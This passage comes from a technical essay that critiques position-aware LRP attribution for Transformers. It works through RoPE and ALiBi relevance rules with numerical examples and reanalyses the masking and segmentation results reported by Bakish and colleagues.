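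With RoPE, token-only LRP loses no relevance, which is the lemma's own starting point. If the rotation is held constant, multiplying by it is a linear layer without a bias, so the epsilon rule with ε = 0 passes all the relevance of the rotated query to the unrotated one. Unlike with additive encodings, there is no positional share to drop. Giving half the relevance to the rotation moves credit from tokens to positions, which may or may not improve an explanation but isn't needed for conservation.

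According to the proof, the queries, keys, values and rotation also receive equal relevance, but the rules give a different result. Leaving the softmax aside, half of the relevance that reaches an attention layer's output goes to the values, a quarter to the rotated queries and a quarter to the rotated keys. The rotations receive half of each quarter, or 1/4 in total, which leaves 1/8 each for the unrotated queries and keys. These shares still add up to one, so the error does not affect the sum.

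They also make the positional share depend on depth. Suppose that in each layer a tenth of the relevance passes through attention and the rest through the skip connection. If the softmax conserved relevance, each layer's sinks would remove 2.5% of the relevance reaching that layer. After 28 layers, position would hold about 51% of the total, regardless of how the model had learned to use its rotations. This is only an illustration, because real layers differ and relevance can be negative.

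All relevance that reaches a rotation has already passed through a softmax, where AttnLRP conserves relevance only if a hidden bias is counted. The lemma's assumption therefore fails at the step where the proof depends on it. Deleting the negative scores at the end then changes the total relevance again, as it did for learned vectors.

### Half of every product

The share of relevance a rotation receives does not depend on its angle. Most programs number positions from zero, so the first token's rotation matrix has an angle of zero in every plane and changes nothing, yet it receives half the relevance of the first token's rotated query and key. The slow planes barely rotate even at late positions. With a base of ten million and a head size of 128, the slowest plane has turned by only 0.004 radians, about a quarter of a degree, at position 32,000. Its rotation still receives half the relevance,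 the same share as the rotation in the fastest plane, which turns by one radian at every step.

The half split can also give position the wrong sign. In the earlier example, the query and key are both (1, 0), in a plane that turns by 0.5 radians per position. When they are two positions apart, their dot product is cos(1) = 0.54. Without the rotations it would be 1, so position lowers it by 0.46. Yet if the relevance equals the dot product, the two rotations together receive +0.27. When the tokens are at the same position, the dot product is 1 and position has no effect on it, but the rotations still receive 0.50.

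These results follow from how the Shapley method divides a product of two factors. When the reference value of both factors is zero, each gets half the credit, because setting either one to zero removes the whole product. The half split therefore matches a comparison between the actual rotation matrix and a matrix of zeros. No position produces a matrix of zeros, which would erase the query. A comparison with another position would use another rotation, such as the rotation by angle zero.

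The formula implies, though Bakish and colleagues do not say so, that the positional score for RoPE measures the whole path through queries and keys. Before the filter removes negative entries, the rotations at a given token and layer receive exactly as much relevance as that token's unrotated query and key together. If a Transformer had no positional encoding, multiplying its queries and keys by the identity matrix before each dot product would change nothing, yet PA-LRP would assign half of their relevance to "positions." Rotations do influence the real scores indirectly, since they help determine the attention weights and thus how much relevance flows back. But a high score at a token may mean only that the match between its content and another token's content mattered.

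This reading also affects how to interpret the maps in language models. A positional map might highlight useful words because the model used their positions, or because attention scores carry useful information that the sum over token dimensions had partly cancelled. To separate these explanations, one could compute a map from the unrotated queries and keys, with the same filter and a separate sink in every layer. Any advantage of the rotation's map over this one would more plausibly reflect positional information, although the filter might still create a difference, as in the example with 9 and −4.

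The amount that position gets also depends on how a programmer writes the computation. Because two rotations combine into one, the same dot product has two equivalent forms:

(M_i q) · (M_j k) = q · (M_{j−i} k)

In the first form, which most models use, the query and the key each pass half of the relevance they receive to a rotation, so position gets half of the score's relevance. In the second, the program rotates only the key, by the difference between the positions, so the query gets half, the key a quarter and the rotation a quarter. The two forms make identical predictions, but the second halves position's share and has one rotation for each pair of tokens instead of one for each token.

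You and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in trained networks. They built two small attention networks without a softmax to classify handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, with an accuracy of about 85%, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave both networks the same scores, but those scores were still inaccurate. Their correlation with the effect of removing each pixel was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for the AttnLRP scores in the two networks.

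Credit does not have to be split in half. Arras and colleagues relate both treatments of attention to rules that researchers had developed for recurrent networks, where a number called the gate multiplies another called the signal. The half split resembles a rule that divides the credit equally between them. CP-LRP corresponds to a rule that gives all the credit to the signal. Applied to RoPE, this second rule gives all the credit to the query or key, as token-only LRP does. In the literature, the rotation's share is therefore either 0 or 1/2, and both values are fixed before anyone examines the model.

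### Splitting a distance into two positions

ALiBi adds a number to the attention score, which makes a division by size possible again. Write A for the part of the score that comes from the query and key, and P = −m·|i − j| for the penalty. The epsilon rule gives the penalty

R(P) = P / (A + P + ε) · R(A + P)

and gives the content the same expression with A on top. With a slope m of 0.5 and a distance of two, the penalty is −1. If the content contributes 3, the score is 2. A relevance of 2 then divides into 3 for the content and −1 for position. The negative sign is right, because the penalty did lower the score. For this step, ALiBi's rule is more informative than RoPE's: a penalty of zero receives no credit, and a larger penalty receives more.

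Bakish and colleagues then pass the penalty's relevance on to the two position numbers. Their models generate text from left to right, so they assume i > j and write the distance as i + (−j). (A token also attends to itself, but its penalty is then zero and there is nothing to pass on.) The slope is a constant and takes no share. Applying the epsilon rule to the sum, with ε = 0, gives

R(i) = i / (i − j) · R(P)

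R(j) = −j / (i − j) · R(P)

The appendix prints the second formula without its minus sign. This looks like a misprint, because the sentences before it treat subtraction as the addition of −j, which requires the sign. With positions 5 and 3, the correct shares are 2.5 and −1.5, which add up to 1. The printed formula gives 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4, so a program that copies it would distribute four times the incoming relevance.

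Even the correct formula has a serious defect:

| Positions of the two tokens | Distance | Share of i | Share of j | Sum with the sign as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| 105 and 103 | 2 | 52.5 | −51.5 | 104 |

ALiBi's penalty depends only on the distance between two tokens, so moving both a hundred places later doesn't change it. The shares, however, become more than twenty times as large, and they no longer cancel in the heatmap because PA-LRP deletes negative scores. In the example with a penalty relevance of −1, position 3 would show 1.5 and position 5 would show nothing. If both tokens were a hundred places later, the 1.5 would become 51.5. Tokens near the end of a long text would tend to look important because their position numbers are large. The scores also depend on whether a program counts positions from zero or from one. Counting from zero changes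 positions 5 and 3 to 4 and 2, and with a penalty relevance of 1, their shares become 2 and −1.

Stopping one step earlier, with the penalty P itself as the sink, avoids this problem. The relevance then belongs to the distance between two tokens and doesn't have to be divided between their absolute positions. The same solution would suit the relative bias of the T5 models, which Bakish and colleagues describe but give no rule for. A heatmap with one number per token would still need a convention for assigning this relevance, such as crediting the token that receives the attention.

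### A model in which position is all that could matter

In Lemma 3.3, Bakish and colleagues claim that existing LRP rules are unfaithful to models that encode position inside attention, especially when predictions depend on positional features. Their example is a tiny model that reads two tokens, each a single number, and has one attention step with a causal mask and a distance bias. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are all zero, so each value is a constant b and neither token's content affects the output.

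For the second token, the model's bias is 1 towards the first token and 0 towards itself. The example adds the distance instead of subtracting it, so it favours the more distant token. The proof multiplies these biases directly by the values, which gives an output of 1 × b + 0 × b = b. Relevance that goes to the values ends in the constant b, and relevance that goes to the attention scores reaches queries and keys that are zero. Every token therefore gets zero relevance, even though doubling the bias would double the output.

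A real attention layer applies the softmax to its scores before using them. In the example, this step turns 1 and 0 into weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output becomes

0.731b + 0.269b = b

Any other bias would give the same result, because the weights always add up to one and both values are the same. With the softmax in place, the output depends on neither the tokens nor their positions, so a map of zeros is a faithful explanation. AttnLRP's softmax rule also gives both attention scores zero relevance in this case, so a positional sink would receive none.

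The example's result therefore applies to a version of attention without a softmax. The more general claim, that token-only attribution can hide the role of position, needs only a small correction.

### Two tokens with different values

Keep the bias scores of 1 and 0 and the zero queries and keys, but let the first token have a value of 2 and the second a value of −1. The output for the second token is now

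0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × (−1) = 1.193

Without the distance bias, both weights and the output would be 0.5, so the bias adds 0.693 to the output. Swapping the two bias scores would make the output −0.193, which would change the answer of a classifier that uses only the sign.

CP-LRP divides the output between the values in proportion to what each added. The first token gets 1.462, the second gets −0.269, and position gets nothing, for a total of 1.193.

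AttnLRP gives half of these amounts, 0.731 and −0.134, to the values and the same amounts to the weights. The total at the weights is 0.597. For the first score, the softmax rule gives

R(s₁) = 1 × (0.731 − 0.731 × 0.597) = 0.295

The second score is zero, so it gets no credit. The content part of the first score is also zero, so the whole 0.295 goes to a positional sink.

| | First token | Second token | Position | Total |
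|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.462 | −0.269 | 0 | 1.193 |
| AttnLRP without a positional sink | 0.731 | −0.134 | 0 | 0.597 |
| AttnLRP with a positional sink | 0.731 | −0.134 | 0.295 | 0.892 |
| Change in output when each is set to zero | 1.462 | −0.269 | 0.693 | 1.886 |

The last row shows the effect of setting one token's value, or the bias, to zero while leaving everything else unchanged. Its total exceeds the output because the tokens and the bias interact, and the effect of each removal includes some of their joint effect.

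The sink gives position a score of 0.295, which is better than zero but less than half of 0.693. Two approximations account for the difference. The first is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the bias only at the actual input, where it is 0.590. The gradient is larger at smaller biases, and averaging it over biases from 0 to 1, as integrated gradients would do, gives exactly 0.693. The second is AttnLRP's half split at the product of weights and values, which cuts 0.590 to 0.295.

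CP-LRP's token scores match the effect of setting each value to zero, and they also depend on position. Swapping the bias scores lowers the first token's score from 1.462 to 0.538 and changes the second's from −0.269 to −0.731. A reader could see that position mattered by comparing the two heatmaps, but could not tell from one alone how much of the 1.462 came from the first token's favoured position.

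The positional score has a further weakness, which comes from the softmax rule's dependence on an irrelevant offset. Subtract 1 from both bias scores, so that they become 0 and −1. The weights are still 0.731 and 0.269 and the output is still 1.193. The first score is now zero and gets no relevance, while the second gets

R(s₂) = −1 × (−0.134 − 0.269 × 0.597) = 0.295

The same 0.295 has moved from the bias towards the first token to the bias towards the second. The model appears to have used the first token's favourable position in the original version and the second token's unfavourable position in the shifted one, but both descriptions fit the same computation. The shift preserves only the sum of 0.295, and the filter for negative scores does not preserve even that. If we add 1 to both scores instead, the credits become 0.590 and −0.295, and deleting the negative one leaves a total of 0.590.

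ALiBi has this freedom. For a query at position 5 and a slope of 0.5, the penalties for keys at positions 3, 4 and 5 are −1, −0.5 and 0. Adding 2.5 to each gives bonuses of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which grow with the position of the key. Both versions give the same predictions, but they can change how much credit the nearest token's position receives. It cannot receive any credit when its penalty is 0, whereas with bonuses it has the largest number to multiply.

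An additive bias also complicates the claim that token-only methods already conserve relevance inside attention. Bakish and colleagues assume that existing rules pass all of a score's relevance to the queries and keys. But a program that runs LRP as a modified gradient times input treats the bias as a constant, so the bias keeps its share of the relevance. With such a program, the 0.295 in the two-token example would disappear from a token-only heatmap, and the positional sink would recover it. Whether the sink recovers lost relevance or takes it from the tokens depends on the encoding and, for ALiBi, on the program.

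### Rotations as elementary operations

Most LRP software has a rule for each type of layer, so new kinds of layer require new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead proposes rules for the elementary operations that make up all layers, such as addition and multiplication. The paper's software, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records to compute gradients. It has rules for 47 types of operation, which cover 31,440 of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 models. The rules cover every recorded operation in Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-270m and Qwen3-0.6B.

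These three models use RoPE, which programs typically compute in a few elementary steps. They split the query into two halves, swap them, change the sign of one, multiply the original query by a table of cosines and the rearranged copy by a table of sines, and add the results. DynamicLRP has rules for slicing, changing signs, joining, multiplying and adding, but none for sine or cosine, and Lee and Millan Arias do not mention RoPE. Coverage is complete anyway, probably because the tables depend only on position numbers. No gradient has to flow back to those numbers, so PyTorch doesn't need to record how the program computed the tables.

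Complete coverage therefore lets relevance pass back through a rotation to the token, but it doesn't give the rotation a score. To score the rotation, one would have to treat the cosine and sine tables as recipients of relevance, as Bakish and colleagues do with the rotation matrix, and would face the same choice about how to divide a product.

The final addition in a rotation shows another choice. PyTorch does not store the two terms of a sum, because the gradient of a sum does not depend on them. DynamicLRP needs them to divide the relevance, so it postpones the division, searches further along the graph for stored numbers, recomputes the terms and then completes the step. The paper calls such a postponed division a promise. Once the terms a and b are known, the first gets

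R(a) = |a| / (|a| + |b|) · R(a + b)

and the second gets the rest. In the earlier plane, the query (3, 1) contributed 1.8 and −0.8 to a rotated coordinate of 1. The epsilon rule would divide a relevance of 10 into 18 and −8. Lee and Millan Arias' rule divides it into 6.9 and 3.1. This avoids large opposing scores, but it counts the −0.8 as support even though it reduced the sum. The same rule would make a distance penalty look like support for the score that it lowers.

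Lee and Millan Arias test the quality of their explanations only on models without RoPE: RoBERTa, Flan-T5, a vision Transformer and VGG16, an image network without attention. In the vision test, they also send relevance only through the values and skip the softmax, as CP-LRP does, so no relevance could have reached a positional encoding inside attention. Their results support operation-level rules as a practical way to run LRP on many models, but the treatment of rotary position remains untested.

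### Giving credit to pairs of features

Research that traces a model's internal computation also commonly holds attention weights constant. *Circuit Tracing*, a method Anthropic published in 2025, represents a model's computation on one prompt as a graph. The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that tend to have a recognizable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The edges show how strongly one feature influences another. The method freezes the attention weights to make these influences linear, so an edge can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

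*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt mentions happy visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off in the next sentence, just after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. That edge is accurate, but it doesn't show the interesting step, which is how the model picked that token out of all the others.

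Their remedy divides each attention score among pairs of features. Suppose the vector at the query's position is a sum of features u_a with strengths f_a, and the vector at the key's position is a sum of features v_b with strengths g_b. In an attention layer without RoPE, and leaving out the scaling, the score is then

s = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b · (u_a · W v_b)

where W combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to capture. The terms add up exactly to the score. No half split is necessary, because the credit for each product stays with the pair.

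In the "Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the attention-score computation of a selected 3–10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When the prompt was changed to "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature pair contributed separately. A "Mary" feature matched a "token after Mary" feature, and "name of aunt or uncle" features matched each other, while mixed pairs made no strong contribution. Scoring query and key features separately would not have shown this pattern.

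A feature such as "token after Mary" is also hard to assign to either token or position. An earlier head has attended to the neighbouring token and stored the result as content. When a later head uses the feature, it is treated as part of the token's vector, although it carries information about word order. PA-LRP can in principle trace the relevance back to the earlier head and credit a rotation there. The method of Kamath and colleagues explains one attention score at a time, so it would list the feature as content, and a user would have to examine the earlier head separately.

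Position remains a gap in the analysis by Kamath and colleagues. They point out that RoPE changes the matrix W according to the tokens' positions, so the scores depend on information that the features do not contain. They expect their approach to extend to models that use RoPE. They also note that their "Sally" example ignores position, which might matter if the text contained several names with titles and the model needed the most recent one. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) similarly writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each pair corresponds to a template in which one feature occurs somewhere before another, which captures their order but not the distance between them.

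The mathematics of the extension is short. With RoPE, each pair's term becomes

f_a g_b · (W_Q u_a) · M_Δ (W_K v_b)

where W_Q and W_K produce the queries and keys and M_Δ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. One can then compute the same term at another distance and subtract. In the single plane from before, a pair with strengths 2 and 3 and the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0) contributes 6 at a distance of zero and 6 × 0.54 = 3.24 at a distance of two. Relative to zero distance, position has lowered this pair's contribution by 2.76. Unlike half of a product, this number is zero when the rotation changes nothing and negative when the rotation weakens the match. It does depend on the reference distance, and a distance of zero, at which a token attends to itself, is a special case that may suit few questions about word order.

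A complete account of an attention weight would also have to include competition between tokens. Kamath and colleagues explain scores before the softmax, but a token can lose attention because another token's score rose. Their method lists negative terms and the terms at other positions, but someone still has to find the important ones by hand. This is a substantial limitation for position, because a distance bias or a rotation affects attention only through the differences it creates between the scores of competing tokens.

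## Tests that mask tokens and image patches

The derivations don't show whether positional relevance improves explanations, so Bakish and colleagues test this by hiding parts of the input in order of their relevance scores and measuring how the output changes. PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in most of these comparisons, usually by a few percent. This is evidence that its scores rank tokens and patches slightly better, but much weaker evidence that the relevance it assigns to position really comes from position.

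### How a masking test works

Suppose a classifier reads the film review "slow but moving" and its logit for "positive" is the sum of −2 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 3 for "moving". The total is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. An attribution method that returned these three numbers would be perfect and should score highly on a masking test.

Ali and colleagues use two versions of the test. In the activation task, which Bakish and colleagues call generation, every token starts as the placeholder "UNK", and the program restores the real tokens in order of score, highest first. In the pruning task, the program starts with the full text and replaces tokens with "UNK" in order of absolute score, smallest first, so it replaces tokens with strongly negative scores late.

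There are also two measures. AUAC, the area under the activation curve, is in effect the average probability of the correct class along the way, and higher is better. AU-MSE averages the squared difference between the logit of the partial text and the logit of the full text, and lower is better. These are the results for the example, averaged over the three steps of restoring one token at a time:

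| Order of restoring | Logit after each step | AUAC | AU-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| By score: moving, but, slow | 3, 3, 1 | 0.88 | 2.67 |
| By absolute score: moving, slow, but | 3, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

The attribution is the same in both rows, but the first order scores better on AUAC and the second on AU-MSE. Restoring the supporting words first raises the probability, but it also raises the logit past its final value, which AU-MSE penalizes. Pruning goes through the same partial texts as the second row, in reverse. So for a method that never gives negative scores, generation and pruning are nearly the same test.

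For images, Bakish and colleagues mask between 10% and 90% of the picture and measure the area under the accuracy curve. Positive perturbation hides the most relevant parts first, so a good relevance map makes accuracy fall quickly and a smaller area is better. Negative perturbation hides the least relevant parts first, so a larger area is better. They run both tests for the model's predicted class and for the correct class, which they call the target.

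All of these scores depend only on how the attributions rank the tokens or patches, not on the attributions' sizes or total. On the handwritten digits where gradient times input failed badly at conservation, Ali and colleagues found that its AUAC was 0.942, against 0.948 for the LRP method that fixed the problem. A masking test therefore can't confirm that it is correct to restore the relevance that older methods lose at the position vectors, as PA-LRP does.

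### Results on language models

Bakish and colleagues fine-tuned three models to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative: LLaMA-2 7B, a quantised copy of it that stores its weights less precisely, and the smaller TinyLLaMA. They also tested LLaMA-3 8B without fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and on predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. They scored tokens with AttnLRP, with the full PA-LRP, and by positional relevance alone.

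In the table below, an up arrow means higher is better (AUAC for language models, negative perturbation for DeiT), and a down arrow means lower is better (AU-MSE and positive perturbation). The language results are for the generation task, and the image results are for the predicted class.

| Model and data | AttnLRP ↑ | Position alone ↑ | PA-LRP ↑ | AttnLRP ↓ | Position alone ↓ | PA-LRP ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
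| LLaMA-2 7B, reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B quantised, reviews | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.785 | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 |
| TinyLLaMA, reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |
| DeiT Base, ImageNet | 52.2 | – | 55.0 | 10.8 | – | 9.9 |
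| DeiT Small, ImageNet | 50.7 | – | 53.5 | 10.5 | – | 9.1 |
| DeiT Tiny, ImageNet | 43.8 | – | 50.1 | 2.8 | – | 3.6 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in every language row, but Bakish and colleagues overstate the result in two places. The full method lowers TinyLLaMA's AU-MSE in the generation task from 8.065 to 4.915, an improvement of 39%. They report 51.41%, which is the improvement from positional relevance alone, with an error of 3.918. PA-LRP also does slightly worse than AttnLRP on TinyLLaMA's AU-MSE in the pruning task, with 4.082 against 4.030, although they write that it does better on all metrics for the fine-tuned models.

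That last pair of numbers is also a reason to doubt the 39%. AttnLRP's error on TinyLLaMA is 8.065 in generation and 4.030 in pruning. If Bakish and colleagues follow the definitions of Ali and colleagues, the main difference between the two tasks is that generation ranks tokens by score and pruning ranks them by absolute score. Ignoring the signs would then halve AttnLRP's error without any information about position. Scores from positional relevance alone are never negative, and their errors in the two tasks differ by less than 1% on all three fine-tuned models, which supports this reading.

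The pruning results are therefore a fairer comparison on AU-MSE, and the gains there are much smaller:

| AU-MSE gain of PA-LRP over AttnLRP | Generation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B quantised | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| TinyLLaMA | 39.1% | −1.3% |

On AUAC, where ranking by signed scores is an advantage, PA-LRP still leads on all three models in both tasks, by between 0.4% and 2.2%. The importance of this small improvement is hard to judge because the tables have no error bars and no random ranking for comparison. Ali and colleagues did include a random ranking in their test of a different model on IMDB reviews, where it had an AUAC of 0.673 and their best method had 0.939. Without a random baseline for LLaMA-2, we can't tell whether a rise from 0.779 to 0.796 is a large or small part of the possible improvement.

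LLaMA-3 8B shows no such gap between the tasks. On multiple-choice questions, PA-LRP reduces AU-MSE by 7.7% in generation and 7.9% in pruning, so the handling of signs is a less likely explanation for this model. The gains on next-token prediction are about 3% on AU-MSE and half a percent or less on AUAC. Bakish and colleagues suggest that these gains are small because the Wikipedia texts are long, which makes shifts in relevance less critical to the prediction.

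They call it surprising that positional relevance alone comes so close to AttnLRP. On the multiple-choice questions, it beats AttnLRP on every measure and has a slightly lower AU-MSE than the full method. But these models all use RoPE, and with RoPE "position alone" could equally be called "queries and keys alone". It is less surprising that a map of where queries and keys matched well would pick out useful tokens.

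### Separate sinks for each layer

Bakish and colleagues also tested PA-LRP on LLaMA-2 7B without its separate positional sink for every layer:

| LLaMA-2 7B, reviews | Generation AUAC | Generation AU-MSE | Pruning AUAC | Pruning AU-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LRP, separate sinks | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP, no separate sinks | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |

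They summarize the benefit of separate sinks as 7%, which is about the average over the four measures. They don't compare the middle row, PA-LRP without separate sinks, with AttnLRP. It does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Adding positional relevance therefore improves the ranking only when the method also keeps the layers apart and adds up their positive parts.

That second step is not specific to position, since one could treat the unrotated queries and keys the same way. PA-LRP may do better simply because it records relevance in the middle of the network, before contributions from different layers cancel at the embedding.

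### Results on images

DeiT uses learned position vectors, so the image experiments test the additive rule. On negative perturbation, PA-LRP does better in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.0 points for the predicted class and 3.5 for the target class. On positive perturbation, it does worse in three of the six: both comparisons on DeiT Tiny and the target-class comparison on DeiT Base.

PA-LRP's loss to AttnLRP on DeiT Base may be due to a misprint. AttnLRP's positive-perturbation score there is 10.784 for the predicted class and 8.032 for the target class, a difference of 2.75. In the other five pairs of positive-perturbation results, the two classes differ by less than 0.8. If the true target-class score were near 10, PA-LRP would have won this comparison.

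On DeiT Tiny, PA-LRP scores 6.3 points better than AttnLRP when the test masks the least relevant patches first, and 0.8 points worse when it masks the most relevant first. So PA-LRP is better at identifying the patches that matter least to the prediction, and slightly worse at identifying the few that matter most. This would happen if PA-LRP spread relevance more evenly over the object, which is how Bakish and colleagues describe its heatmaps.

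In their examples, which include a snake, a bird and a shark, AttnLRP highlights a few scattered patches, such as the bird's beak, while positional relevance covers more of the animal. They suggest that positional relevance captures structure and broader regions. However, some of the broader coverage may come from deleting negative shares in every dimension. A patch whose contributions nearly cancel then still gets a clearly positive score, which fills the gaps between the strongest patches. Comparing PA-LRP with an AttnLRP map filtered the same way would show how much of the difference remains.

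The paper also shows heatmaps for two film reviews. In an enthusiastic review of *Hamlet*, PA-LRP assigns more relevance to the closing sentence, which calls it one of the greatest films of all time, and less to scattered tokens elsewhere. This looks more sensible to a reader, but the model might have relied on the scattered tokens. Two reviews are also too few to establish a pattern.

The segmentation tests replace such impressions with numbers. Bakish and colleagues apply a threshold to turn each heatmap into a black-and-white mask, then compare it with a mask of the object. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels on which the two masks agree. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the area that both masks mark by the area that at least one of them marks, and averages the result over images. Suppose an object covers 10 of 100 pixels and the heatmap's mask marks 8, of which 6 lie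 on the object. The intersection is 6 and the union is 12, so the score for that image is 50%. Pixel accuracy is 94%, because the masks also agree on the 88 background pixels that neither marks.

| DeiT size | Pixel accuracy, AttnLRP | Pixel accuracy, PA-LRP | mIoU, AttnLRP | mIoU, PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.2 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Small | 72.1 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| Tiny | 74.8 | 76.6 | 52.9 | 55.9 |

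PA-LRP does best in every comparison. Bakish and colleagues define a third score, mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds, but leave it out of their table. Their quantitative image results also omit positional relevance alone, although they list it as a variant in the masking tests. Their claim that positional relevance alone performs at the level of AttnLRP on images therefore rests on the example heatmaps. PA-LRP's gains also don't track position's share of the relevance, since DeiT Small has the largest share but DeiT Tiny has the largest gains.

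Segmentation tests measure whether a heatmap covers the object, not whether it is faithful. Bakish and colleagues mention boats, which usually appear on water. If a model recognizes a boat partly by the water, a faithful map should highlight some water, which will lower its segmentation score. Positional relevance could also score well for a trivial reason. Photographers tend to put objects near the middle, so a map that favoured the middle of every image would overlap with many objects. One could check this by averaging the positional maps of many images and using the average as the heatmap for each new image. If the average scored nearly as well as the individual maps, those maps would contain little information about the individual picture.

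Together, the experiments cover rotary encodings and learned vectors. The June 2025 preprint by Bakish and colleagues tests no model with sinusoidal encodings or ALiBi, and the abstract of their NeurIPS version mentions no such test. This gap matters most for ALiBi because its rule gives larger and larger scores to tokens late in a text. A masking test on long reviews might well have exposed this increase.

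### Masking removes the token and leaves the position

When "UNK" replaces a word, it takes that word's position, and the words after it keep theirs. In DeiT, a blanked patch still gets the position vector for its location. A masking test therefore removes the token from a position-token pair but leaves the position in the input.

The test therefore scores positional relevance by how well it predicts the effect of removing content. Position is crucial to a model that looks only at the last word of a review, for example, because the same word would have no effect anywhere else. A masking test would give a high score to any method that ranked that word as most relevant, whether the method credited the word, its position or both. Even a perfect score would not show how to divide the credit between them.

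A control experiment could show whether the gains depend on position. Researchers could insert an identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, after each rotation. They would then treat the rotation as a constant and give the identity matrix the share and the sinks that PA-LRP gives to the rotation. The model's predictions would stay the same, but the new "positional" map would show relevance assigned to a matrix that contains no positions.

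The dummy would get credit because the half split treats it like any other factor. In (2 × 1) × 3 = 6, for example, the factor of 1 receives 1.5, a quarter of the credit, even though multiplying by 1 doesn't change the product.

The rotation's map raises the AUAC on LLaMA-2 7B from 0.779 to about 0.796. If the dummy map did the same, the improvement would come from the extra relevance of queries and keys in each layer. If the AUAC stayed near 0.779, the rotations would have contributed something that an arbitrary matrix does not.

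If Bakish and colleagues' program stores the halves from the query and the key as vectors, the two maps must be identical, because a rotation's share does not depend on its angle and the dummy would receive the same amount. The maps can differ only if the program first divides the relevance among the entries of the rotation matrix and then deletes the negative entries. The angle would then affect how much the filter removes, so the experiment would be worth running. Bakish and colleagues report no such control.

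The additive rule needs a different dummy, because a vector of zeros would receive no credit. One could write each input as z = (e + p − p̄) + p̄, where p̄ is the average of all position vectors, and assign to p̄ the share that normally goes to p. Since p̄ is the same for every patch, it doesn't indicate where a patch is. If DeiT's heatmaps improved as much with p̄ as with p, the improvement would have little to do with position.

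### A comparison with leaving out one token at a time

PA-LRP also inherits any weakness of AttnLRP, the method that it extends. You and colleagues, in their preprint of October 2025, test AttnLRP against a more direct standard. Leave-one-out removes a single token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

LRP and leave-one-out give the same scores in a purely linear network, but they can differ in a Transformer. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token, so a 500-token review takes 500 runs plus the original, whereas LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. LRP would be a useful shortcut if its scores were close to those from leave-one-out.

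You et al. used 12-layer BERT models fine-tuned to judge sentiment on IMDB reviews and on the shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They removed each token by changing the attention mask so that no other token could attend to it, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they computed the correlation between these changes and the attribution scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

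The last two columns below give the masking test results as the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. A larger gap is better. Attention rollout is an older method that multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Masking gap, SST | Masking gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
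| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP comes much closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP does. On IMDB the difference is only 0.01, which You and colleagues suggest is because longer texts contain more features that go together. Integrated gradients does badly throughout, despite the formal guarantees that make it attractive for comparing positions. Its scores depend on the choice of reference, but You and colleagues do not report results for different references.

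The bottom row shows that the two standards disagree. On IMDB, leave-one-out's gap is less than half of those for CP-LRP and AttnLRP, but it would be the largest if leave-one-out scores were the truth and masking tests measured closeness to them. One possible reason is redundancy. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone may change little because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. A masking test removes many tokens together, so a ranking does better if it puts both words near the top. The IMDB test also removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time, while the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens. We therefore can't infer from PA-LRP's advantage in masking tests whether it would also come closer to leave-one-out, and Bakish and colleagues didn't measure that.

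### The softmax step

You et al. argue that the softmax step causes much of the difference between AttnLRP and leave-one-out. Their comparison with CP-LRP doesn't isolate that step, because AttnLRP also divides relevance between attention weights and values, which CP-LRP does not.

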